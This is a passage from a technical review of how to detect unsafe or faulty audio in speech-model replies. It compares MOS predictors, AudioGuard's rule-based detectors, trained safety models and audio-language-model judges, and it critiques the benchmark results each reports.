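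Asonitis and colleagues set all clips to the same loudness before scoring them. An evaluator who does the same needs to measure loudness first, because the adjustment would hide a reply that is painfully loud throughout. They also found that training a speech generator to raise a single predictor's score made its speech worse according to other judges and human listeners. An evaluator should therefore test with a different predictor from any the developer used in training.

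#### Inserting artifacts on purpose

In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic judges detect faults that people can hear. They generated clean speech with two commercial systems and introduced ten kinds of error by changing the text, the requested emotion or the audio. Three linguists listened to every clip and marked each kind of error as present or absent, and their majority decision became the correct answer. The final set had 860 clips, with equal numbers of good and faulty clips for each kind of error.

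For glitches and noise, GPT-5 chose one or two artifacts for each faulty clip from a list of 25, and software added them to the clean speech. The list covered:

- compression damage and clipping, which makes loud sounds harsh
- white noise, pink noise, crackle and electrical hum
- dropouts, stutters and scrambled fragments
- pitch and timing faults, echoes, and damage to the frequencies

Each of the 70 clips with inserted artifacts was supposed to contain at least one clearly audible artifact. By majority vote, the linguists called 19 of these clips clean, and they tied on two more. Such misses are one reason to use several listeners when setting a standard for a classifier. After balancing, 56 clips remained for this part of the test, half of them faulty.

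The MOS predictors did well on these clips. Bamgbose and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen clean clip scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC for glitches and noise |
|---|---|
| Audiobox Aesthetics, production quality | 0.92 |
| Audiobox Aesthetics, content enjoyment | 0.92 |
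| Audiobox Aesthetics, content usefulness | 0.86 |
| DNSMOS-Pro, two versions | 0.82 and 0.78 |
| NISQA | 0.76 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.72 |
| Audiobox Aesthetics, production complexity | 0.07 |

The last score is low because the predictor usually rated the faulty clips as more complex. Reversing the scale would give an AUC of 0.93, which makes this predictor as informative as the best of the others. An evaluator who assumed that higher scores always meant better audio would usually judge the faulty clips to be the better ones.

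Four audio-language models did much worse: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-2-Mini. Bamgbose and colleagues asked each model three times and took the majority verdict. They tried four kinds of prompt, with and without a transcript. The table shows the correlation between the verdicts and the linguists' labels when the models received a transcript and a simple question about naturalness. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

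| Error | Clips | Audiobox production quality | UTMOSv2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitches and noise | 56 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Unsuitable speed | 128 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Change of voice | 66 | −0.38 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Mispronounced word | 110 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Unsuitable emotion | 46 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

If a model flagged half the clips, a correlation of 0.24 would mean it was right about 62% of the time. No audio-language model had a statistically significant correlation for glitches and noise, whichever prompt was used. The test had only 56 clips, so it could have missed a weak ability to detect these sounds.

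More detailed instructions didn't help. One prompt mentioned buzzing, clicks and cut-off syllables, but the correlations for glitches stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. When the researchers asked for ten separate verdicts at once, six of the eight combinations of model and transcript setting gave every clip the same verdict on glitches. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on the clips where all three linguists agreed, with a correlation of 0.38 when given the simple prompt and no transcript.

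None of the predictors reliably detected mispronounced words. Audiobox's production-quality score tended to be higher for clips in which the voice changed, so a MOS predictor is a poor substitute for a voice check.

Bamgbose and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, because they meant the inserted errors to be obvious and natural ones may be subtler. The clips were also short, with most sentences about seven or eight words long, so even a brief glitch took up a noticeable part of the recording. Dropouts and stutters were on the original list of errors but not in the final set, and the study did not test gunshots, screams or music. Its results support using MOS predictors for noise and distortion, but they don't apply directly to a half-second glitch in a long reply.

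#### Finding artifacts in generated speech

In *Speech Quality-Based Localization of Low-Quality Speech and Text-to-Speech Synthesis Artefacts*, Kuhlmann, Werning and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that speech generators had produced by themselves. Their predictor gives every 20-millisecond frame a quality score. They chose a threshold that few frames of human speech fell below, then applied it to audiobook sentences from two text-to-speech systems, discarding low-scoring segments shorter than 100 milliseconds.

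| Speech | Recordings | Recordings with a flagged segment |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | About 5,000 | 407 (8%) |
| F5-TTS | About 10,000 | 1,481 (15%) |
| StyleTTS2 | About 10,000 | 555 (6%) |

The software flagged human recordings slightly more often than StyleTTS2 recordings, so the share of recordings flagged does not measure how many have synthesis faults. To check the flags, nine speech experts listened to some of the lowest-scoring segments and to random segments from the same sources. They judged the flagged segments to be natural, undistorted speech less often than the random ones. The most common fault in F5-TTS recordings was speech that was too fast, while StyleTTS2 often produced severe noise or distortion, or no speech at all. The experts heard only the worst of the flagged segments, and each segment had at most one rating, so precision for milder flags is uncertain.

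Because the encoder also uses the surrounding audio, a sound such as a click may lower the frame scores of clean speech next to it. Kuhlmann and colleagues reduced this effect by training the predictor to represent a short piece of audio the same way whether it received the piece alone or within the whole clip. In tests on human recordings with synthetic pieces spliced in, this raised precision from 0.34 to 0.62 for one model design but lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.33. Many of the synthetic pieces sounded good, so a quality predictor could not be expected to find them all.

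*XSQ-AST* (2026) also locates faults in synthetic speech. To test it, the researchers hand-picked 30 clips because their faults were confined to particular moments, then had listeners highlight the parts that sounded wrong. The test can therefore show whether the software finds the right moment, but not how often it would flag ordinary speech by mistake.

### Sounds that nobody listed

A classifier with fixed labels can report only the sounds on its list. If a speech model produced a jingle like the ones OpenAI has described, SoundGuard could correctly give every listed sound a low probability, and the result would look the same as for a clean reply. Lowering the thresholds would mostly add false flags for the listed sounds.

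A test set built from the same list of sounds as the classifier cannot show whether the classifier misses sounds that are not on the list. A classifier could detect 99% of gunshots and screams and still miss every imitation advertisement. Few people would have thought to list unrequested advertisements before a ChatGPT user reported one.

In anomaly detection, the evaluator collects many normal replies in the approved voice and flags anything that differs too much from them. This could catch a jingle, a dog's bark or a new kind of glitch without labelled examples of any of them. Kuhlmann and colleagues' method works partly in this way, since it uses human speech to set the threshold. The main drawback is that acceptable but rare sounds can be flagged too. In an informal test, their predictor gave low scores to laughter and throat-clearing, probably because its training data contained few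 examples. An anomaly detector for a voice assistant would need normal examples of laughter, whispering and character voices, or it would flag them constantly.

Open-vocabulary audio models make it easier to extend the list of sounds an evaluator checks for. Developers train a sound encoder and a text encoder together, so that a recording of a siren and the words "a siren" have similar embeddings. An evaluator can then search for "an advertising jingle" by typing the phrase, without training a new classifier. The evaluator still has to think of the phrase, and has to set and test a threshold for it because a similarity score is not a probability.

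An audio-language model could describe a clip in its own words. Bamgbose and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it would mention a faint buzz, though it might do better with a jingle or a barking dog, which are easier to name. An evaluator can combine the methods by using fixed labels for the most harmful sounds and sending the strangest remaining clips to a listener. If the listener keeps hearing the same unlisted sound, a text search can find more examples, which the developer can use to train a new label.

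## Combining the audio and transcript results

A test of a speech model can produce a transcript score, a voice-similarity score and a probability for each listed sound in the same reply. The evaluator must combine these into one verdict. They can flag the reply if any result is bad, or only if certain results occur together, such as a child's voice and sexual words. With enough labeled examples, they can also train a model that takes in all the scores and returns a single probability.

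### Flagging a reply if any result is bad

Flagging a reply when either the audio or the transcript check finds a problem makes sense when the policy forbids each problem by itself. For example, a spoken threat breaks the rules in any voice, and so does a copy of the user's voice, even if the words are harmless. GPT-4o's live safeguards worked this way. The text classifier could block a reply for its words, as Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* describes, and the voice classifier could cut off a reply for its voice.

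When a harm affects both the words and the sound, one detector can catch cases the other misses. Suppose a text grader catches 80% of shouted threats and a detector for angry shouting catches 50% of them. If their errors are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

The drawback is that false alarms add up. If detector i wrongly flags a share fᵢ of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is:

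1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

With a rate of 1% for each detector, the totals are:

| Number of detectors | Combined false-positive rate | False flags per 10,000 harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 199 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 394 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 773 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1,821 |

Eight detectors would cover a text grader, AudioGuard's child-voice label and its six sound-event labels. One odd recording often sets off several detectors at once, which lowers the combined flag rate. But the combined rate can't be lower than the highest rate for any single detector.

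AudioGuard's list of public figures could cause far more false alarms, because it has more than 6,000 names. If each name wrongly matched only 1 in 10,000 ordinary voices, and the errors were independent, about 45% of ordinary voices would match at least one name.

To keep the combined false alarm rate at 1% with eight detectors, a developer would have to reduce each detector's rate to about 0.13%, which requires stricter thresholds that miss more real cases. Dropping labels that no rule uses is often better. An evaluator who is only measuring a model can also accept the false alarms and have listeners remove them.

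### Requiring two results together

Flagging a clip when either its audio or its transcript is risky on its own does not work for compositional risks, which come from the combination of the two. For example, an audiobook service might allow erotic fiction for adults and children's stories with young-sounding characters, but forbid sexual content in a child's voice.

| Reply | Child-voice score | Sexual-content score | Policy |
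|---|---|---|---|
| Children's story in a child's voice | 0.92 | 0.03 | Allow |
| Erotic fiction in an adult's voice | 0.04 | 0.95 | Allow |
| Sexual content in a child's voice | 0.92 | 0.95 | Block |

With a threshold of 0.5, the child-voice score alone would wrongly block the children's story, and the sexual-content score alone would wrongly block the adult fiction. Blocking a reply when either score reaches the threshold would block both. Only a rule that requires both scores to reach the threshold classifies all three replies correctly.

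Kang and colleagues write AudioGuard's rules in this form. If s is the list of voice and sound scores, c is the list of content scores, and τ is a threshold, rule r applies when:

φᵣ(s, c) = (sₖ ≥ τₖ for every sound label k in the rule) ∧ (cₗ ≥ τₗ for every content label l in the rule)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the rule applies only if every test is true. For sexual content in a child's voice, the tests are 0.92 ≥ 0.5 and 0.95 ≥ 0.5, and both are true.

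A rule can also contain one test, such as a gunfire score of at least 0.5. AudioGuard works through a list of rules, so a developer can write single-test rules for sounds that the policy always forbids and paired rules for compositional risks. Each rule leads to an action, such as allowing the audio, blocking it or sending it for review. When rules conflict, a priority order determines the action. A developer can change the rules without retraining any detector. OpenAI has a wider range of responses for GPT-Live, including steering a reply, but does not explain how its checks combine evidence from the sound and the words.

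The priority order also lets developers make exceptions. To permit sirens in news reports, a developer could place a rule that allows audio labeled both "siren" and "news report" above one that blocks sirens. AudioGuard would first need labels for sirens and news reports, because its content labels cover only risks.

#### Errors in a paired rule

A paired rule misses a violation if either detector misses its part. If each detector catches 90% of cases and their errors are independent, the rule catches only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of violations.

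The rule's false-alarm rate depends on what else is in the recording. If each detector has a 2% false-positive rate, the rule will wrongly flag about 0.04% of weather forecasts in an adult's voice, because both detectors have to be wrong. It will wrongly flag about 2% of erotic fiction in an adult's voice, because the sexual-content detector is correctly positive and only the voice detector has to be wrong.

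AudioGuard allows different thresholds for different rules, which is useful for detecting serious harms. A developer could lower the child-voice threshold to 0.3 in the rule about sexual content and send the doubtful cases to a reviewer. The same threshold in a rule that blocked all children's voices would cause many more false alarms.

AudioGuard could also miss unsafe audio because of how it computes content scores. Kang and colleagues trained its text classifier to choose one label per transcript. If the label probabilities sum to 1, as is usual for such classifiers, a transcript that is both sexual and threatening might score 0.48 for sexual content, 0.47 for harassment and 0.05 for safe. The combined probability of unsafe content would be 0.95, but neither unsafe label would reach 0.5, so no rule that requires a content score of at least 0.5 would apply. Scoring each label independently,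 as SoundGuard does for sounds, would avoid this.

### AudioGuard's parallel paths

AudioGuard analyzes the sound and the words at the same time. SoundGuard computes voice and sound scores directly from the audio. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper large-v3 and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a small language model that Kang and colleagues trained to label text as safe or as one of 15 kinds of risk.

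The two paths can run at the same time, so the total time is close to that of the slower path. The whole system took 1.4 seconds per clip on one graphics card, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio ran on their developers' servers, so their times include sending the audio over the internet. The comparison is useful for someone choosing a service, but it doesn't measure how much computing each model needs.

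#### Training on transcription errors

TextGuard has to check transcripts with missing punctuation and misheard words. To train it for this, Kang and colleagues turned written training examples into speech with TTS software and transcribed the speech. This raised its accuracy on content from 0.902 to 0.936 for the speech part of AudioSafetyBench and from 0.932 to 0.959 for the ElevenLabs attacks, removing more than a third of the errors in both cases.

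They also used this round trip in the evaluation, so the test mostly contained the kinds of error TextGuard had been trained on. Whisper can invent phrases when it transcribes noise, but clean synthetic speech probably causes few of these errors. Given a recording of a crash, for example, Whisper could pass TextGuard a sentence that nobody spoke. AudioSafetyBench doesn't measure this problem because it scores clips without speech only on the sound label.

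#### Choosing the thresholds

Kang and colleagues tested five settings, using the same threshold for sound and content each time. The table gives the share of clips that AudioGuard labeled correctly:

| Both thresholds | Speech | Non-speech sounds | ElevenLabs attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.532 | 0.327 | 0.358 |
| 0.3 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.866 |
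| 0.7 | 0.743 | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.809 |
| 0.9 | 0.332 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.404 |

The average stays above 0.80 at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, so AudioGuard doesn't need an exact setting. Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results at 0.1 to excessive flagging and those at 0.9 to missed cases. But they did not test different thresholds for the two detectors, which would be more informative when one detector is weaker than the other.

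The table also doesn't show which threshold would work best in practice. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, and harmful clips are much more common in AudioSafetyBench than they are likely to be in a voice assistant's replies.

### How AudioSafetyBench was built

AudioSafetyBench has 13,535 English clips. One portion tests spoken content with 4,275 unsafe clips and 4,275 hard benign ones, which are harmless but easy to mistake for violations. Including the benign clips is a strength, because a system that flagged everything would get half of this portion wrong.

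Kang and colleagues translated 1,350 of the examples into each of 16 other languages, which brought the total to 30,150 clips in 17 languages, including the 8,550 English content clips. They trained TextGuard on safety labels in English only, and its F1 score was 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French and 0.562 in Hindi. It improved on the untrained model in every language, but a paired rule would still be much less reliable in Hindi than in English.

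Three people checked the examples, and Kang and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. The reported 100% agreement therefore results from this selection and does not show that the labels are easy to apply. Removing disputed clips gives a clear standard but probably makes the test easier than real moderation.

#### Results

A system's verdict on a clip with speech counted as correct only if both the sound label and the content label were right. Kang and colleagues also used four existing safety tests, one of which, AdvWave, Kang and Li had helped to create. The published scores give these averages:

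| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| Non-speech sounds | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| ElevenLabs attacks | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Average of these three | 0.866 | 0.613 | 0.470 |
| Average of the four other tests | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Average of all seven | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |

AudioGuard's average lead over Gemini 3 is 0.25 on AudioSafetyBench but only 0.04 on the other four tests, which may contain fewer of the risks AudioGuard was designed for. When a test's categories didn't match their own, Kang and colleagues checked only whether each system labeled a clip safe or unsafe. They also treated the speaker as unknown if the test did not name one. The overall average therefore mixes tests of compositional risk with tests that mostly concern the words.

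The largest differences were for celebrities' voices combined with misinformation or terrorism. General models often detected the harmful words but not the voice. AudioGuard's accuracy fell modestly, from 0.832 to 0.793, when Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into the speech clips.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

#### How the clips were chosen

Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe clip only if moderation based on the transcript alone had missed it. This was a sensible way to collect hard cases, but AudioSafetyBench therefore can't measure how often transcript-based moderation misses harm. Suppose a speech model gave 1,000 harmful replies and a transcript-based grader caught 900. The grader would have a recall of zero on a benchmark built from the remaining 100, even though it had caught 90% of the original harmful replies.

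The TikTok study by Ye and colleagues is better evidence about ordinary use, because its samples came from three months of traffic in more than 100 languages. At least three people labeled each sample, and up to six labeled the ambiguous ones. A high-confidence violation label needed a lead of at least two votes, even if some labelers disagreed. Replacing the transcript with the audio improved moderation of sexual content but made little difference for violence. Transcripts also caused false alarms when words looked dangerous in writing but were harmless in the context of the audio or video.

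Neither study measures the mistakes that speech models make spontaneously. People made the TikTok recordings, and Kang and colleagues assembled many of their clips from sound libraries or made them with voice-cloning software. A cloned celebrity's voice may stay the same throughout a clip, while a speech model might switch to another voice for half a second. An evaluator could get more relevant evidence by saving a random sample of the model's replies and having people label both the words and the sound.

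#### Scores that don't fit together

Some of AudioGuard's published scores contradict one another. If a system is right about the sound in a share a of clips and right about the content in a share b, the share in which it is right about both must satisfy:

a + b − 1 ≤ joint accuracy ≤ the smaller of a and b

The upper limit applies because a joint verdict can't be correct if either part is wrong. Accuracy would reach the lower limit if sound and content errors never occurred in the same clip. The lower limit also assumes that both tests judged the content the same way.

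| System and test | Sound only | Content only | Possible joint accuracy | Published joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard, speech | 0.832 | 0.936 | 0.768 to 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3, speech | 0.357 | 0.934 | 0.291 to 0.357 | 0.357 |
| AudioGuard, ElevenLabs | 0.790 | 0.959 | 0.749 to 0.790 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 3, ElevenLabs | 0.732 | 0.902 | 0.634 to 0.732 | 0.732 |

AudioGuard's joint score on the ElevenLabs attacks is 0.10 above the highest possible value. The speech scores are possible but suspicious, because the joint and sound-only scores are identical for all six systems tested. One of them, Audio Flamingo 3, was right about the content of only 52.3% of the speech clips. Identical scores would mean it was right about the content of every clip whose voice it correctly identified, which is very unlikely. Some of the published joint scores may be sound-only scores.

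The scores for clips without speech also conflict, since Gemini 3's joint and sound-only accuracy should be equal there but differ by 0.18.

AudioGuard would still lead on speech after a correction, because even its lowest possible joint score, 0.768, is more than twice Gemini 3's highest. On the ElevenLabs attacks, its lead could be as small as 0.02 if the sound-only figures are right. As of June 2026, Kang and colleagues' page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had no links to a model or dataset that other researchers could use to recompute the scores.

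### Training one model on both results

A trained model can weigh the scores against each other instead of applying a fixed threshold to each. A simple version is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s + w₂c))

Here s is the child-voice score, c is the sexual-content score, and p is the estimated probability of a violation. Training on labeled examples sets b, w₁ and w₂. Suppose it gives b = −7 and w₁ = w₂ = 5, and the model flags any reply with p of at least 0.5. It agrees with the paired rule on the three audiobook examples but not on these borderline ones:

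| Child-voice score | Sexual-content score | Paired rule at 0.5 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | Flag | Pass (p = 0.18) |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | Pass | Flag (p = 0.55) |

The trained model doesn't flag audio when both signals are weak, but it can when one is very strong and the other is just below the threshold. This is useful if the labeled examples show that such cases are violations. The model works best when violations are common enough to provide many examples and the policy rarely changes. For a rare and serious harm with a clear definition, a written rule is usually safer because a developer can check exactly what it will do.

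*Lie to me* (2026), a study of company earnings calls, suggests how much a second score can add. The researchers used recordings of 1,039 calls to predict which companies would file their financial reports late, and 212 did. They measured the results with AUC, which here is the chance that a late filer scores higher than a company that files on time.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text scores | 0.553 |
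| Audio features | 0.818 |
| Text scores and one audio score | 0.851 |
| Text scores and detailed audio features, trained together | 0.897 |

Most of the useful information was in the audio, but adding the text helped somewhat. A more flexible text-only model scored 0.520, slightly worse than logistic regression. The most detailed combined model had more than 400,000 weights in its first layer, which is a lot to train with 212 late filers. The researchers tested each model on companies it had not trained on, which guards against memorizing particular companies. The size of the gain may still not carry over to safety, where text is often much more informative than it was here.

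#### Models that receive the audio directly

Several recent safety systems use one model trained on the audio itself instead of on scores from separate detectors. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SALMONN-Guard, which is built from a general audio-language model and checks speech, other sounds and any accompanying text together. Its roughly 10,000 training examples included 986 with harmful sounds behind harmless speech.

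SALMONN-Guard missed 5.16% of test clips of this kind, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 88.56%. SALMONN-Guard had no false alarms on 400 harmless clips. This is strong evidence that a specialized model can learn to use sounds that a general one often ignores. However, Yang and colleagues describe the harmless clips only as free of harmful content, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for recordings with acceptable sound effects, such as a siren in a film.

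The paper's totals are less clear. SALMONN-Guard's overall miss rate is 11.32% in the results table but around 20% in the text. The table's caption lists 1,364 clips with harmful sounds and 717 with multi-speaker conversations, but the 11.32% is correct only if these counts are swapped. If there are 717 harmful-sound clips, a 5.16% miss rate on them means 37 misses.

A developer can't tell from such a model's single verdict whether the words or the sound caused the flag, so Ba and colleagues gave their detector, ToxiAlert, two outputs. One estimates separately whether the words and the delivery are toxic, and the other chooses a category, such as sexual content or violence. ToxiAlert identified the source correctly for 80.2% of test clips, compared with 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first output also seemed to help the model learn, since accuracy at separating toxic from harmless clips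 fell from 86.3% to 81.7% without it.

ToxiAlert did worse on DeToxy-B, a collection made by other researchers. It caught 80.9% of the toxic clips, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless clips, was 72.3%. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless clips. Some of these flags may reflect a difference in definitions, because DeToxy-B labels clips only by their words. Flagging harmless words spoken in a threatening tone would count as a false alarm there but as correct in Ba and colleagues' own test.

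In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to moderate text, images, video and audio, and to write out its reasoning before each verdict. The larger version had an average F1 of 86.0% across five collections of harmful audio prompts. Its scores ranged from 100% on one collection to 45.4% on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech, even though its training data included examples from MuTox.

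These results do not show whether a single model is better than AudioGuard's separate detectors. GuardReasoner-Omni and AudioGuard were both tested on two of the same collections, but Zhu and colleagues report F1 for GuardReasoner-Omni, while Kang and colleagues report accuracy for AudioGuard. GuardReasoner-Omni also had an advantage on one of these collections, Jailbreak-AudioBench, because it was trained on examples from it. Its F1 there was 99.95%. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same recordings of a speech model's replies, with the same policy and with thresholds set to give both the same false-positive rate.

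## Using one audio-language model as the judge

Separate detectors and trained safety models both depend on labeled examples. An evaluator can avoid most of the labeling by giving the clip and a written policy to a general audio-language model, which accepts both sound and text, and asking it for a verdict. A model used this way is an audio-language model judge.

### The case for one general judge

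Unlike a laughter detector, a judge receives the whole conversation, so in principle it can apply a policy that forbids laughter unless someone has just made a joke. It can also consider tone, which AudioGuard has no labels for, and report a sound that nobody listed, such as an advertising jingle.

The policy is also easy to change. If the developer decides to allow laughter, the evaluator edits one sentence of the prompt. With AudioGuard, by contrast, a new rule can use only the labels its detectors already have.

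Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJudge*, compared a general judge, GPT-4o-Audio, with three models trained on people's ratings of speech quality. Each system had to choose the better of two clips. The table shows how often it was right:

| System | Human rating time needed | English | Mandarin | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | About 100 hours | 77.5% | 71.5% | 53.5% |
| MOSANET+ | About 25 hours | 85.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
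| SALMONN-FT | About 650 hours | 82.0% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Under 0.2 hours | 71.0% | 74.5% | 64.0% |

The trained models were clearly better than the judge in English. In Thai, which they were not trained on, the judge did slightly better than all of them with only four examples in its prompt. A general judge is therefore most attractive when an evaluator has little labeled data.

Judges can also rank whole speech models well. Manakul and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the answers of 13 models, with separate prompts for the words, the delivery and the sound quality, and took a majority vote. The ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with people's preferences. But a ranking averages over many clips, so mistakes on single clips partly cancel out. This averaging doesn't help a safety test that has to find one bad clip among thousands, as safety tests often do.

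### Cost, prompts and order

Using three prompts per comparison triples the cost. If the evaluator also repeats every comparison with the clips in the opposite order, 10,000 comparisons take 60,000 calls to the model. Judges can also be slow. In Kang and colleagues' timings, Gemini 3 took more than twice as long per clip as AudioGuard, including the time to send the audio over the internet.

Small changes in how clips are presented can greatly affect the judge's accuracy. When Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Audio whether two pronunciations of a word matched, it was right 46.0% of the time with the clips in separate files and 66.0% with the clips joined into one recording. Better prompting helped less on some other tasks. With the prompt that worked best overall, the judge identified the faster of two clips 55.3% of the time, compared with 77.8% for people, and correctly judged whether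 two clips had the same speaker 70.0% of the time, compared with 83.0% for people.

Some judges mostly respond to the order of the clips. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) presented pairs of clips in both orders. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position in both orders in every comparison, so it was right exactly half the time. On the easy task of choosing a clean clip over a copy with noise as loud as the speech, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% of the time and GPT-Audio 51%.

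GPT-Audio's result is less surprising given that developers use these models in voice assistants, where it is useful to pick out words despite noise. Manakul and colleagues added noise almost as loud as the speech to spoken answers and found that GPT-4o-Audio kept 73% to 93% of its verdicts on the answers' content, depending on the type of verdict. They suggest that training has taught such models to extract words despite noise. This training may also make a model worse at reporting the noise itself.

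### Relying on the words

General models often judge a speaker's state from the words rather than the voice. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether they could tell from a voice that a person was in pain. The models did no better than chance on neutral sentences but were nearly perfect when the speakers described their pain. One model family also gave many false alarms, with gpt-realtime answering "pain" for 85.0% of the neutral clips in which the speaker was not in pain.

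*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found a similar problem with emotion. The models tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral, whatever the voice sounded like, and also when there were no words. A model used as a judge could therefore label a wordless scream "neutral".

A prompt can instruct the judge to rely on the sound. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a system for comparing translated speech, instructs its judge to use transcripts only to locate audible evidence, such as a pause or a laugh, and to call a tie if it hears no concrete difference. But a model may not follow such instructions. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested six models on 3,594 items about emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm, including cases where the text contradicted the voice. The researchers then tried to strengthen the audio signal inside the models, but no setting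 restored answers based on the sound.

### Judging unsafe dialogues

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe had audio-language models rate the safety of whole conversations. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. For every turn, GPT-4o wrote unsafe replacements covering eight kinds of harm, such as hate, deception and violence, at five levels of severity. Text-to-speech software read each replacement in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues, each with one changed turn.

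Five people checked a sample of 160 dialogues. On average they recognized 97.2% of the unsafe ones, but they called 15.3% of the harmless ones unsafe, perhaps because they were following the survey's instruction to look for safety problems.

The main comparison used three audio-language models (Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and MERaLiON) and LLaMA, which accepts only text. Each audio-language model judged the dialogues from the audio alone, from the transcript alone and from both. Every judge gave a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

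Ivry and Watanabe measured the results with "sensitivity" and "specificity", but they defined both terms unusually. Sensitivity is the smallest drop in average score from the harmless dialogues to any severity level. Specificity is the share of the ten pairs of severity levels for which the average scores are in the right order.

Suppose harmless dialogues average 0.80 and the five severity levels, from mildest to worst, average 0.70, 0.65, 0.66, 0.40 and 0.20. Sensitivity is the smallest drop from the harmless average, 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Of the ten pairs of levels, only levels 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so specificity is 9/10. Neither number measures how many dialogues the judge would flag, which also depends on the threshold.

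#### Audio, transcript or both

The table gives each judge's best results when the transcripts were exact:

| Judge | Best sensitivity | Input | Best specificity | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.457 | Transcript | 0.941 | Transcript |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.280 | Both | 0.824 | Transcript |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.231 | Both | 0.800 | Both |
| MERaLiON | 0.23 | Audio | 0.937 | Transcript |

The text-only model, LLaMA, had the highest sensitivity and specificity. Its lead in sensitivity was large, but its lead in specificity over MERaLiON was small enough to be due to chance. LLaMA may be a better judge of text than the other models, so comparisons within one model are fairer. Audio Flamingo 3 had a sensitivity of about 0.28 with the transcript, whether or not it also had the audio, and only 0.154 with the audio alone. Adding audio to the transcript barely changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity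 (0.229 to 0.231) but raised its specificity from 0.667 to 0.800.

Audio helped more within particular kinds of harm. Specificity was higher with audio and transcript together than with the transcript alone in seven of the eight categories, including hate (about 0.71 versus 0.54) and deception (0.76 versus 0.61).

The results show that adding audio doesn't automatically improve a judge, even when the audio contains every harmful word. However, the test favors transcripts because GPT-4o put the harm into the words. The dialogues contain few background sounds and no deliberate changes of voice, so the results don't show that a transcript is enough to detect artifacts.

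Ivry and Watanabe also published a table with three more judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash put all the severity levels in the right order with any input, but its sensitivity was at most 0.08. MiniCPM-o 4.5 gave some unsafe dialogues higher average scores than the harmless ones and ranked the severity levels almost entirely backwards. Some of the original judges' scores in this table are very different from those in the main comparison. Audio Flamingo 3's sensitivity with both inputs is 0.048 instead of 0.280, and Qwen2-Audio's specificity with the transcript alone is 1.0 instead of 0.667. The main comparison covers the whole collection, so the table may cover a smaller sample, and it is safer not to compare scores between the two.

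#### Prompts and position

Ivry and Watanabe tried five prompts, including a basic one, one with scored examples and one that asked for step-by-step analysis. Changing the prompt changed sensitivity by as much as 0.4 and specificity by as much as 0.27. In 14 of 24 combinations of judge, input and transcript source, the prompt with the best sensitivity was not the one with the best specificity. They chose prompts on one set of dialogues and measured the results on another. An evaluator should do the same, because if the best of five prompts is chosen and scored on the same test set, it will look better than it is.

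Scores also depended on where the unsafe turn was. Ivry and Watanabe compared sensitivity when the harm was in the last turn with sensitivity when it was in the first, then averaged the size of the difference over dialogues of each length. For LLaMA, the average difference was 0.310, about two-thirds of its overall sensitivity. Adding audio to the transcript increased Qwen2-Audio's average difference about tenfold, from 0.029 to 0.294, but barely improved its sensitivity. Ivry and Watanabe suggest scoring each turn separately when stable results matter.

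#### Noisy transcripts and altered prosody

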